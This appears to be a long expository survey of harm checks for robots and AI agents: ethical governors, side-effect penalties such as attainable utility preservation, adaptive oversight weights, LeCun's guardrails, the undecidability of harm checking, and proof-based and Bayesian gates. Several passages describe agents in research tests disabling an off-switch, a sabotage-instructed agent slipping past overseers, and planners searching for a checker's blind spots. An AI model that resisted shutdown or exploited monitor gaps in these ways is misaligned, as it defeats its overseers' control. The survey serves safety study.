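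They describe three ways this could happen. A manufacturer might build in subtle unethical behaviour to exploit its customers. If the ethical rules are adjustable, a user or support engineer might choose bad settings, by mistake or on purpose. Most seriously, hackers might change the rules in a whole fleet of driverless cars. Encryption would help, and so would making each robot verify its rules with a secure server, but they doubt that either would stop a determined attacker prepared to steal the keys.

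The two versions of the paper differ on what should happen when verification fails. In the 2016 version, the failure disables the robot. In the 2018 version, it disables only the ethical rules and the robot keeps running, so an attacker could remove the check by making verification fail. The same attack on the 2016 design would stop the robot, which might also be dangerous if the robot were a car on a motorway.

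### Arkin's governor for weapons

A few years before the Bristol experiments, Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed an *ethical governor* for armed military robots. It sits between the software that proposes to fire and the hardware that fires, and uses rules to decide whether to veto each proposal. Some rules are prohibitions, such as one from the laws of war against attacking a target near a cultural landmark. Others are obligations from the mission's rules of engagement. The governor permits lethal force only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation requires it. Otherwise, the robot holds its fire and continues its mission.

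The governor therefore permits or blocks attacks. Once an attack has passed the rules, another component compares weapons and firing positions to keep collateral damage low. If the damage would still be too high for the military value of the target, the component evaluates less powerful weapons. If none is acceptable, the attack does not go ahead.

Arkin's group built a prototype in a simulation environment. The design assumes that the robot can identify legitimate targets accurately and quantify its uncertainty, so the governor could permit an attack on a civilian whom the robot confidently misclassified as a combatant. Changing the rules that encode the laws of war requires two-key permission, which offers some protection against the tampering that Vanderelst and Winfield describe. But their argument still applies, because a program that can find the firing position with the least carnage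 has the estimates it would need to find the one with the most. The science writer Paul Hyman reports that Arkin did not know whether the US Department of Defense intended to use the governor.

### Winfield's change of mind

In 2016 Vanderelst and Winfield advocated ethical robots, as long as legislation prevented their misuse. Two years later they concluded that, even with strong governance, the risk of someone corrupting a robot's ethics raised "serious doubts" about building ethical decisions into safety-critical machines. Winfield writes in *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (Robohub, 2018) that he used to think the benefits outweighed the risks but is no longer sure.

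Vanderelst and Winfield accept that hackers can also attack a car that has no ethical rules. They think it would be much harder to turn such a car into a weapon, because an explicitly ethical robot concentrates control of its behaviour in a few rules. That is plausible, but the case against including the check depends on how much harder it would be and on how the added risk compares with the accidents that a working check would prevent, and their experiments do not measure either.

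The title of Winfield's 2025 account, which he based on a talk, still expresses the same doubt. He writes that no ethical robots are in real-world use and that there probably won't be any for some years. He considers the ethics of the people who make and use robots more pressing, because driverless cars, assisted-living robots and smart toys are developing so quickly. In March 2026, he discussed new standards for ethics and transparency in robotics on Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 148*.

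## Harm as a cost inside the objective

The weighted sum that steered the e-puck robots is a simple example of a harm cost. No separate part of the system can veto an action, so how much the robots are restrained depends on the weight given to harm.

Suppose a task is worth 100, the only plan for it does 40 units of harm, and the designer has given harm a weight of 3. The plan scores 100 − 3 × 40 = −20 and doing nothing scores 0, so the system refuses. If the task is worth 1,000 instead, the same plan scores 880 and the system proceeds. The designer would need a weight above 25 to make it refuse, so she has to know in advance how much a task could ever be worth.

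An infinite weight on harm prevents a valuable task from outweighing it, but then the smallest difference in estimated harm decides everything. If doing nothing carries a 1% chance of injury and finishing the task carries 1.0001%, the system does nothing, however valuable the task is. That gap is one in a million, far below the error of any realistic world model, so the choice depends on noise in the estimates. The designer could instead apply no penalty below a threshold of, say, 2% and an infinite penalty above it. Both plans would then pass and the task would decide between them, but the penalty would have become a gate that only allows or blocks plans. A penalty that weighs harm against the task needs a finite weight and a measure of harm to multiply it by.

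### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose a measure that needs no list of harms. They work in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A factory robot that breaks a machine, they argue, spoils almost every job that uses the machine, including the job its designers meant to specify but got wrong. The robot should therefore avoid actions that change how well it could do other jobs. They call the method *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP. It replaces the reward R with

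R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here s is the present situation, a is the proposed action, ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and λ is the weight. Each i is an auxiliary goal, which the agent uses only for measurement. Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward the agent could collect on goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting slightly less. The first sum adds up how much the action changes these values compared with doing nothing. Dividing by the second sum removes the units.

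The auxiliary goals can be random. In the experiments, each goal assigned a random reward between 0 and 1 to every state of a small grid, and the agent normally had 30 goals. In one grid, a crate stands between the agent and its destination, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for arriving. It can push the crate down into a corner, where the crate stays stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer route that leaves the crate movable. The ordinary reward ignores the crate, and an agent without the penalty pushed it into the corner. With the penalty, five random goals were enough to make the agent take the longer route.

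An example with invented numbers shows how the penalty changes this. Suppose the auxiliary values for doing nothing add up to 100. Jamming the crate shifts them by 22, because some of the random goals gave high rewards to arrangements the agent can no longer reach. The longer route shifts them by 3 and takes two extra moves. At the paper's discount of 0.996 per step, that delay multiplies the final reward by 0.992. Arriving also adds a penalty of exactly λ, because it ends the episode and all the auxiliary values drop to zero.

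| Route | Approximate score | With λ = 0.67 | With λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, crate jammed | (1 − λ) − 0.22λ | 0.18 | 0.988 |
| Long, crate movable | 0.992(1 − λ) − 0.03λ | 0.31 | 0.982 |

With a penalty weight of 0.67, the paper's usual value, the agent spares the crate. At 0.01, saving two moves outweighs the penalty, so the agent no longer spares it. Above 1, reaching the goal scores below zero, so the agent never finishes. Turner and colleagues also found that the side effect returned at small weights, and they suggest that designers start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful.

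The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that avoids being switched off keeps its ability to do almost everything. In another grid, the agent is shut down after two steps unless it disables an off-switch. A version that penalised only losses disabled the switch, and so did a version that used the formula as written, which looks only one step ahead. If an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, disabling the switch now is worth 250 and waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable it on the next step. The penalty is therefore 1 instead of 250. A version that used a perfect world model to simulate nine steps of doing nothing predicted the shutdown and did not disable the switch.

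AUP measures the agent's own abilities, so harm to people counts only as far as it affects those abilities. In the grid that tests for injury, bumping into the human removes the human from the grid, which changes what the agent can do afterwards. AUP would not penalize an injury that left the agent's options unchanged.

### What to compare the action with

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues had already proposed a related measure, *relative reachability*, which penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) defines reachability in terms of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps to a state and γ is a discount. With γ = 0.996, a state ten steps away scores 0.96 and an unreachable one scores 0. The measure requires a score for every pair of states, or a million scores for a world with a thousand states, whereas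 AUP requires one learned function for each auxiliary goal.

Both measures need a baseline to compare the agent's effects with, and a bad baseline can cause harm. Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraints use the world's starting state, which works if only the agent changes anything, as they assumed. In one test grid, a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent should leave it alone. An agent that used the starting state as its baseline blocked the pallet, because its penalty covered changes that others had begun.

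Another option is to compare the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted. In a different grid, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. Agents with this baseline collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

Turner and colleagues therefore compare acting with not acting at each step. With this stepwise baseline, a penalty on gains as well as losses, and the nine-step simulation, attainable utility preservation (AUP) behaved correctly in all five grids. Relative reachability, with a baseline in which the agent never acted and a penalty on losses alone, behaved correctly in three. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five with their design choices, so the comparison is mostly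 evidence for those choices and weaker evidence for the auxiliary goals. The stepwise baseline also assumes that doing nothing is a sensible standard, which it isn't for a driver on a motorway.

### Results in SafeLife

The grids had a few dozen states and one side effect each. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. An agent moves through the grid and can create or destroy cells, and patterns it disturbs may keep changing long after it leaves. The paper says that both AUP and relative reachability needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

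Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, adapted AUP to this test. The agent earned rewards for building grey patterns or removing red cells. The reward ignored green cells, and the side-effect score measured how far the final green cells differed from what they would have been without the agent. Since random goals over billions of states are too hard to learn, they used a single auxiliary goal. They first recorded what the agent saw as it wandered at random for 100,000 steps, then trained a network to compress each view into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. They compared this method with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

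| Task | Reward compared with no penalty | Side effects compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, static world | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns, new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

Avoiding side effects with AUP didn't reduce performance in three of the four tasks, although SafeLife's creators had speculated that it must. Turner and colleagues suspect that AUP's penalty also helped the agent learn. A simpler penalty on every changed cell caused fewer side effects than AUP in two of the static tasks but earned less reward. In the world where new cells appeared at random, an agent with the simpler penalty usually earned no reward because it wandered erratically.

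The researchers tested the agents only in the environments used for training, and side effects tended to increase with the number of environments. When the penalty had five times its usual weight, the agent became more cautious, and at still higher weights it stopped moving. The penalty shapes the agent's habits only through training. The agent can do damage while it learns, and once trained, it does not estimate the harm of each action before taking it. Turner and colleagues warn that where the penalty lowers performance, competition may lead developers to compromise on safety.

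### A weight that changes during use

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, bring the AUP penalty to language-model agents and apply it at run time. The agent gives each available action a value U. Several overseers, which can be smaller language models, score the same action and a cautious baseline action a₀. The system then takes the action with the highest

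U(s, a) − λₜ × Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where qᵢ is the score from overseer i. The overseers replace AUP's auxiliary goals, and they need not agree on what the agent should do.

After each step the system observes the loss ℓ, which is 1 for a violation and 0 for none in the simplest case, and adjusts the weight:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓ − α)

α is the rate of violations that the designer will accept, and η sets how fast the weight moves. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.1, a violation raises the weight by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01. The weight holds steady when one step in ten brings a violation.

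They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games with labels for harm, deception, theft and other violations. Five small models oversaw a larger one, each checking for a different kind of violation. The baseline was to pick the choice with the fewest violations. These are the averages for one game, over ten runs of 100 steps.

| Setting | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
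| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 |

The loosest target cut violations by about 40% without visibly reducing reward, while the strictest reduced reward by more than a quarter. A separate call to the larger model determined what counted as a violation, so the figures exclude any harm it did not detect. In a second test, on software repairs, the stronger agent had secret instructions to sabotage part of its work. With a target of 10%, sabotaged repairs got through in 9.7% of cases, but the share of problems solved fell from 29% to 15.3%.

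Overman and Bayati also prove that a large enough weight makes the system choose the baseline every time. That weight is the largest ratio of gain to penalty among the available actions, so it grows with what is at stake. For the task worth 1,000 with 40 units of harm, it is 25. Their guarantee is that after n steps the average loss is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

where λ̄ is that weight and λ₀ the starting one. With λ̄ = 25, a start at zero, η = 0.1 and a target of 10%, the bound is about 35% after 1,000 steps and 12.5% after 10,000. The proof also assumes that the baseline is harmless and that every other action differs from it in at least one overseer's eyes.

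The controller raises the weight after harm has occurred, which may be tolerable when the harm is a lie in a text game. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes and should work alongside monitoring of individual actions.

### LeCun's guardrails

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Yann LeCun (2022) proposes a machine that counts harm as a cost when it plans. The machine uses its world model to search for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. Part of that cost, the *intrinsic cost*, is hard-wired. Another part, the *critic*, learns to predict future intrinsic cost. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the intrinsic cost covers such things as damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints, and the machine weighs it together with task-specific costs.

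Unlike the SafeLife agent, this machine would make a new estimate of harm for each plan, including plans unlike anything in its training. The 2022 paper requires that neither learning nor outsiders can change the intrinsic cost, which would also protect it against the tampering that worried Vanderelst and Winfield. But the paper lets another module, the configurator, modulate the intrinsic cost to suit the situation, so a guardrail could remain in place but have less influence on the machine's choices.

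The intrinsic cost is also a single number. If the planner adds it to the task cost, a guardrail is a harm cost, and a large enough gain on the task can outweigh it. To make the guardrail a gate, the designer would have to give violations an infinite cost.

LeCun has kept to the general plan. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that plan actions "so as to fulfill an objective". Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he expects future systems to be objective-driven with built-in guardrails. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he calls search "absolutely crucial" to intelligence and describes its two components, one that looks for solutions and one that checks them. That conversation is about science and does not cover what a guardrail would contain.

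Steven Byrnes, who works full time on designing such cost functions, complains mainly that the 2022 paper doesn't explain how to compute the intrinsic cost. It offers only a few phrases about what the cost might include (Byrnes, 2023, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*). Some of the suggested terms could make the machine harder to control. If a low battery raises the cost and people might decline to recharge it, the machine has a reason to secure its own power supply.

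Other terms are meant to make the machine kind, such as one that assigns a low cost to seeing joy in nearby humans. Nobody can write that as a formula, so Byrnes guesses how an engineer might build such a term. People would rate video frames for whether a human is happy, in pain or praising the robot. A network would learn to imitate the ratings, and the engineer would freeze the network and make it part of the intrinsic cost. Byrnes objects that people kept on a heroin drip, praising the machine in their delirium, might get excellent scores.

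The frozen network may misjudge scenes unlike those that people rated, and the critic may misjudge plans unlike any the machine has tried. Byrnes argues that planning makes both errors worse, because the machine searches for whatever scores best. In one of his examples, the machine edits films of happy people and finds that certain odd textures raise the score. Freezing the network stops it from drifting but also preserves such errors. Also penalizing unfamiliar plans might help, though Byrnes expects the obvious ways of doing this to cripple the machine's ability to learn and invent.

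One reader of the post pointed out that the intrinsic cost would receive the world model's internal representation instead of raw video. Byrnes answered that this might reduce the first error but would make the ratings harder to collect, since people would have to label codes they cannot read. He also asked how a frozen module could keep interpreting a world model that keeps learning. A longer reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests changes to LeCun's architecture, including an "altruism controller". It concedes that the result would not be provably safe and says the same of most other practical approaches. In a comment on Byrnes's post, the controller's proposer suggests slowing the world model's learning, perhaps so much that its higher levels hardly change in five years. That would give people time to keep up but sacrifice much of what LeCun wants from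 a machine that learns.

Byrnes's criticism is strongest for terms like kindness. It is weaker for a limit on the force of a robot's arm, which an engineer can write as code without training data. But that limit covers only harm from excessive force.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, named the general form of this problem "nearest unblocked strategy". Arbital's page of that title explains that if a system ranks plan X highest and its designers add a penalty to exclude X, the next-best plan may be the one most similar to X that escapes the penalty. Suppose a software agent has to free disk space and its designers put a heavy penalty on the delete command. Overwriting each file with an empty one frees the same space and destroys the same work. The designers can penalise that too, but the objective still favours the closest substitute for deletion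 that they haven't thought of.

Search also finds random errors in the check. If a check has a 99% chance of flagging each harmful plan, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of n harmful plans passes is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Harmful plans examined | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 30 | 26% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

Bringing the figure for 300 plans down to 5% would require a check that misses no more than about one harmful plan in 5,800. When harm is a cost in the objective, any underestimate of a plan's harm raises its score, even if the check detects some of the harm. The highest-scoring plan is therefore more likely than the average plan to be one whose harm the system has underestimated.

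If the check misses a harmful plan, the system carries it out only if it scores higher than every harmless alternative. The mistake may never matter if a harmless plan does the job just as well. The danger is greatest when doing harm is a shortcut to the goal, as jamming the crate was.

The argument is also weaker when the search is short. The agents in MACHIAVELLI had about five choices at each step, and even if all five were harmful, the chance of a miss would be 5%. LeCun notes that most interesting search problems are intractable, so no machine examines every plan. Weld and Etzioni's planner can stop at the first acceptable plan. But a system that tries again after every refusal is still searching, and the formula gives the same result whether the system tries 300 plans one at a time or compares them all at once.

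The result changes more when the check makes the same error on many plans. If the 300 plans fall into ten families and the check gives every plan in a family the same result, the chance of a miss drops from 95% to 10%. If a single error would affect all the plans, the chance drops to 1%, but all 300 pass if that error occurs. Adding a second check with independent errors would reduce the original 95% to about 3%. Two checks trained on the same data may well make the same mistakes, in which case the second adds little. A check that gives cautious estimates when its uncertainty is high can also help, but only if its uncertainty is high for the plans it gets wrong.

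The formula assumes independent errors and random search, which is not the worst case. A planner that minimises a cost uses each score to decide where to look next. If small changes to a harmful plan gradually lower its estimated harm, the planner can follow them to a plan that passes in far fewer than 300 attempts.

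## The proof that no checker can recognise every harmful program

The search argument began with a check that misses 1% of harmful plans. Better engineering could lower that figure, but *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no check can judge every computer program correctly. The theorem is sound, but it is narrower than that title suggests. It is also narrower than the title of the Max Planck Society's announcement, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*.

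### The halting problem

A program halts if it eventually stops, as a program that counts from 1 to 10 does. A program that starts from 1 and keeps adding 1 until it reaches a negative number never halts. The halting problem is to find one procedure that can work out, in a finite time, whether any given program halts on any given input.

Running a program can't always tell us whether it halts, because a program that is still going after a year might halt the next day. Even tiny programs can run for a long time before halting. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a Turing machine (the simple abstract computer used in the theory) that has only five internal states and halts after 47,176,870 steps.

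Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no such procedure exists. If there were one, called Halts, somebody could use it to write a program called Contrary. Contrary takes the text of any program P and uses Halts to check whether P would halt when given its own text as input. It then does the opposite, looping forever if Halts returns yes and stopping if Halts returns no. When Contrary is given its own text, a yes from Halts makes it loop forever and a no makes it stop. Halts is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. Computer scientists call a problem like this *undecidable*.

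### The harming problem

Alfonseca and colleagues define the *harming problem* in the same form. A function Harm(R, D) takes a program R and its input D. It must return TRUE if running R on D would harm humans and FALSE otherwise. They assume a perfect harm specification, so the difficulties in defining harm play no part in the proof. It has five steps:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, with two instructions. The first runs T on I in isolation from the outside world, so that this cannot hurt anyone. The second runs a routine that harms humans.
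3. If T halts, HaltHarm reaches the second instruction and does harm. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never gets there and harms nobody.
4. Give the text of HaltHarm to the harm checker. TRUE means that T halts, and FALSE means that it doesn't.
5. A checker that was always right would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. No procedure can do that, so no such checker exists.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a concrete case. Let T go through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halt at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Mathematicians know of no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, but they have no proof. Proving that the resulting HaltHarm program is harmless would prove the conjecture. Pérez-Acle ran a program of this kind for up to a million steps, and it did nothing forbidden.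 A similar program, built on the false claim that every square is below one million, took the forbidden action at step 1,001.

The argument also applies to properties other than harm. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that every non-trivial property of what a program computes is undecidable, where "non-trivial" means that some programs have the property and others do not. For example, no procedure can tell for every program whether it accepts exactly one password. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out that, strictly speaking, the theorem does not cover harm done during a run either, because that is a property of the run and not of the function the program computes. The direct reduction from the halting problem covers that case.

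### What the theorem rules out

The theorem is that no procedure can avoid both misses and false alarms over all programs and inputs. Alfonseca and colleagues extend this result to containment. They assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, and they count it as containable only if a control procedure stops it whenever it would harm humans and lets it act otherwise. A procedure that blocks everything would contain the machine in the ordinary sense, but it fails this definition because it also blocks harmless actions.

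Harm may still be detectable in a particular program, even though no checker can recognise it in every program. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge made this point in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is easy to predict. Likewise, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), Amer, Kinczel and Long recall an older result of the same kind. Cohen proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is a virus, yet people still find antivirus software worth running.

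The theorem also does not establish how often a checker will be wrong. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods might reduce the error rate to an "arbitrarily small, yet positive" level, a concession missing from their 2016 preprint. Amer and colleagues prove that if no algorithm can decide a rule, every check on it makes infinitely many mistakes. But those mistakes can still be a tiny share of all cases, and Amer and colleagues stress that their results set no minimum for the average error.

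Pérez-Acle measured the error on 2.2 million random programs. Among the longest, with 24 instructions, a test that examined the first 8 steps missed 30.2% of the harmful programs. Examining 32 steps reduced this to 0.2%, and examining 128 steps caught them all. He concludes that the obstacle rarely arises in ordinary programs but always arises in programs written to defeat the check. A planner that searches for whatever the check will pass is closer to the second case, even if nobody intended it to be an adversary.

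The proof also requires programs that can run without limit. If a program may run for at most T steps, a checker can simulate all T steps to see whether the program does harm. However, a checker cannot always reach the right verdict faster than by running the program. A program can run the checker on the program's own text and then do the opposite of the verdict, so any verdict that arrives early enough for the program to act on it is wrong. Pérez-Acle wrote such a program against each of eight checkers, for time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the checker that simulated the full run was ever right. Later results in complexity theory, such as *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), also show limits on what filters can do when they are weaker than the system they watch.

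Many harm checks judge one action at a time, such as sending an e-mail or moving an arm ten centimetres. The theorem does not rule this out. Weld and Etzioni's planner judges each action from a list of its effects. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor that sees every action beforehand, and can stop it, can exactly enforce any rule that names the harmful actions. If the action is to run a script, the monitor also has to watch what the script does. Someone still has to name the harmful actions, which is hard when the harm comes from their later effects.

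### Refusing whatever lacks a proof

A checker will miss no harmful program if it refuses every program it cannot prove harmless. Suppose the only possible harm is deleting a file that has no backup, and a program can do this only with a delete command. Under the simplest rule, the checker refuses every program whose text contains that command. Under a better rule, it ignores delete commands that the program can never reach.

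| Program | Harmful? | Simple rule | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the files | No | Runs it | Runs it |
| Deletes paper.tex | Yes | Refuses | Refuses |
| Deletes paper.tex if 1 = 2 | No | Refuses | Runs it |
| Deletes paper.tex on finding an exception to Goldbach's conjecture | Nobody knows | Refuses | Refuses |

Neither rule misses a harmful program, but only the simple rule raises a false alarm on the third program. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, refusing the fourth program is also a false alarm, but a checker that requires proof must refuse it until somebody proves the conjecture.

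More sophisticated rules would clear more programs, but no rule clears every harmless program without also clearing some harmful ones. For any checker that never clears a harmful program, Pérez-Acle constructs a harmless program that the checker refuses. This program searches for evidence that the checker would accept as proof of the program's safety, and does harm if it finds any. If such evidence existed, the checker would clear a harmful program. Since it never does, no such evidence exists, and the program searches forever without doing harm.

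A person who trusts the checker can follow this reasoning and conclude that the program is harmless, although the checker cannot clear it. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) proves a similar result for any AI system that never makes false claims and that people assume to be reliable. Such a system cannot solve some program-checking tasks that a human can easily solve, with proof.

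The number of harmless programs a checker refuses depends on its rule and on the programs. Pérez-Acle examined every machine of three, four and five states in a simple model. A rule that refuses any machine with a forbidden operation cleared 71.9% of the harmless three-state machines but only 47.3% of the harmless five-state ones. All these machines could be checked exactly, so the crude rule caused the losses, not undecidability. On all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions, more careful methods certified 98.2% on safety and made no mistakes.

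The eBPF verifier, a checker of this kind already in use, examines small programs that extend an operating system's kernel, admits those it can prove safe, and rejects the others. A programmer whose harmless extension is rejected can rewrite it in a form that is easier to verify. Refusals are a more serious problem when the blocked output is needed for safety. Amer and colleagues warn that a guard may withhold a warning or a remedy, so blocking more is not necessarily safer.

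### Systems built to be checked

Alfonseca and colleagues knew that developers can verify restricted kinds of programs, but they thought this would not help with superintelligence. They argued that a machine that helped with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need an unrestricted programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input.

CSER replies that engineers could design even a very capable AI not to run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people have reasons for what they choose to calculate. This answers the argument from the theorem, because a machine that can run every program will not necessarily do so. But developers would have to impose the restriction themselves. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) notes that developers write almost all of today's agents in general-purpose languages such as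 Python and JavaScript, to which Rice's theorem applies.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building systems from parts with proven properties, joined by operations that preserve those properties. It also requires that the system always halt. An ordinary neural network already meets this requirement, because it performs a fixed number of calculations for each input. A checker could in principle test all 2ᴸ possible inputs of L bits, but at a billion tests a second, testing every 100-bit input (about twelve typed characters) would take about 40 trillion years.

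Melo and colleagues therefore suggest checking each output during use. A judge function receives the input and the output and returns true or false. If it returns false, the system replaces the output with a default that the judge accepts. This gate guarantees that every output satisfies the judge, however the network works inside. It can make the system less useful, since the default may be a poor answer, and it depends completely on the judge. Melo and colleagues say that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

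The guarantee can also fail when developers run the network in a loop to build an agent. The loop may never end, so there may be no final output to judge. A judge that approves each step separately still hasn't approved the whole sequence, and the Bristol consequence engine has the same weakness. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. This makes the agent's properties decidable, but they point out that it doesn't align the agent with human values or make verification practical.

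### Hardware that runs only proven code

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) would require a proof before any program could run. It builds on *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s. Each program comes with a mathematical proof that running it will meet a formal specification. The computer checks the proof first and refuses to run the program if the proof is missing or wrong.

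They want a global standard requiring every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to build in this check. They compare it to drug approval, where a company has to satisfy experts before it can sell a medicine, except that the hardware would enforce the rule automatically. The requirement would extend beyond computers. DNA synthesis machines, for instance, would not operate without a proof of safety, in order to stop a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus.

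This does not contradict the theorem, because the hardware never has to decide whether an arbitrary program is harmful. Whoever submits the program has to find the proof. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so finding one can be very hard, but checking one is easy. A checker for the proof language MetaMath takes only 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the proof's length. A simple, trusted checker could therefore control a far more capable, untrusted system. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker. People would keep control of the specification, with help from AI.

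Programs that carry such proofs would be hard to build. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that they will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify, so AI would have to turn what a network has learned into ordinary code. In 2023 they acknowledged that fully automated verification was not yet powerful enough. The verified operating-system kernel seL4 had taken its human authors a "gargantuan effort".

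They also argue that this is the only path to guaranteed control. If a safety property of a finite machine has no proof, they reason, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful enough AI may find it. The first step is right in principle, because if the property holds, checking every state of the machine would prove it. But a machine with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ states, so the proof may be too long for anyone to write down, and a system may still be safe even if nobody has found a proof. The argument is a better reason to demand proofs where a single failure would be disastrous than to conclude that nothing else can work.

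### A proof about a model

Even a correct proof covers only the written specification and world model it uses. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that formal verification works on fully specified systems of rules, while physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that a proof only shifts the problem to showing that the world model is accurate enough.

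A commenter on Dickson's post gives an example from software, where exact models should be easiest to obtain. A program can carry a proof that it will never run two motors in opposite directions at once. But to prove that it will never send a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in a database server on the internet, a programmer would have to describe that server and everything else the program might affect. The programmer could instead prove that the program affects nothing, but such a program would be useless. The commenter expects the same problem to be much harder for synthetic DNA and human biology.

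The commenter was replying to Omohundro, who had written that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary software, because they can design systems to be verifiable. In the same comment, Omohundro argues that the fundamental laws of physics are completely known for everyday conditions and that engineering already has formal models based on them. Another commenter replies that engineers choose different approximations for each application and often rely on measurements instead of deriving everything from those laws. Omohundro also describes the more limited aim of protecting infrastructure such as software, cryptography and computer hardware against attack by AI.

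That aim is more realistic because the specification can describe the protected device. "Nobody gains access without valid credentials" is a property of one computer, which Tegmark and Omohundro consider fairly easy to state formally, whereas "This program harms nobody" is a claim about everyone the program might affect. Better theorem provers would make the access property easier to prove, but they would not provide the missing description of the world needed to prove the harm claim. Even the access proof depends on the physical machine matching its model, and Tegmark and Omohundro list tamper detection and provably valid sensors among the unsolved problems.

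## Bounding the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues guard against a wrong world model by keeping many models and weighting each by how well it explains the evidence. Their harm check blocks an action if its probability of harm is too high under a plausible but pessimistic model.

The paper contributes to *guaranteed safe AI*, a research programme that Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024. The programme combines a world model, a harm specification, and a verifier that tests actions against the specification. In the paper, the world model is a probability distribution over hypotheses, and H = 1 stands for harm. For each action, the verifier computes an upper limit on the probability of harm and compares it with a threshold. It does this during use because developers cannot test every situation beforehand.

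Bengio and colleagues compare the hypotheses to a committee of wise people, exactly one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if the others outvote the member who is right. Always adopting the most pessimistic estimate would be safe, but a single crank could block everything, so the check also has to account for each member's credibility.

### Theories, priors and posteriors

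A *theory* is a full hypothesis about how the world produces the data that the system observes, and it also gives a probability of harm for each action. The *prior* is the weight a theory has before any data arrive. The *posterior* is its weight afterwards, which is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability of the data under that theory:

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ)

Here τ is a theory and D is the data so far. Suppose a software agent plans to delete a folder to free disk space, and harm means that someone permanently loses work. The numbers are invented.

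| Theory about the folder | Posterior | Chance of harm if true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache: it holds temporary files | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| Shared: another program also uses the files | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Drafts: a colleague keeps her only drafts there | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The products add up to 0.053, which is the average chance of harm over the three theories. A gate that compares this average with a threshold of 0.1 allows the deletion. Bengio and colleagues instead pick the theory with the largest product and use its own estimate of harm. This *cautious theory* is "drafts", and its estimate is 0.5, so the gate blocks the deletion.

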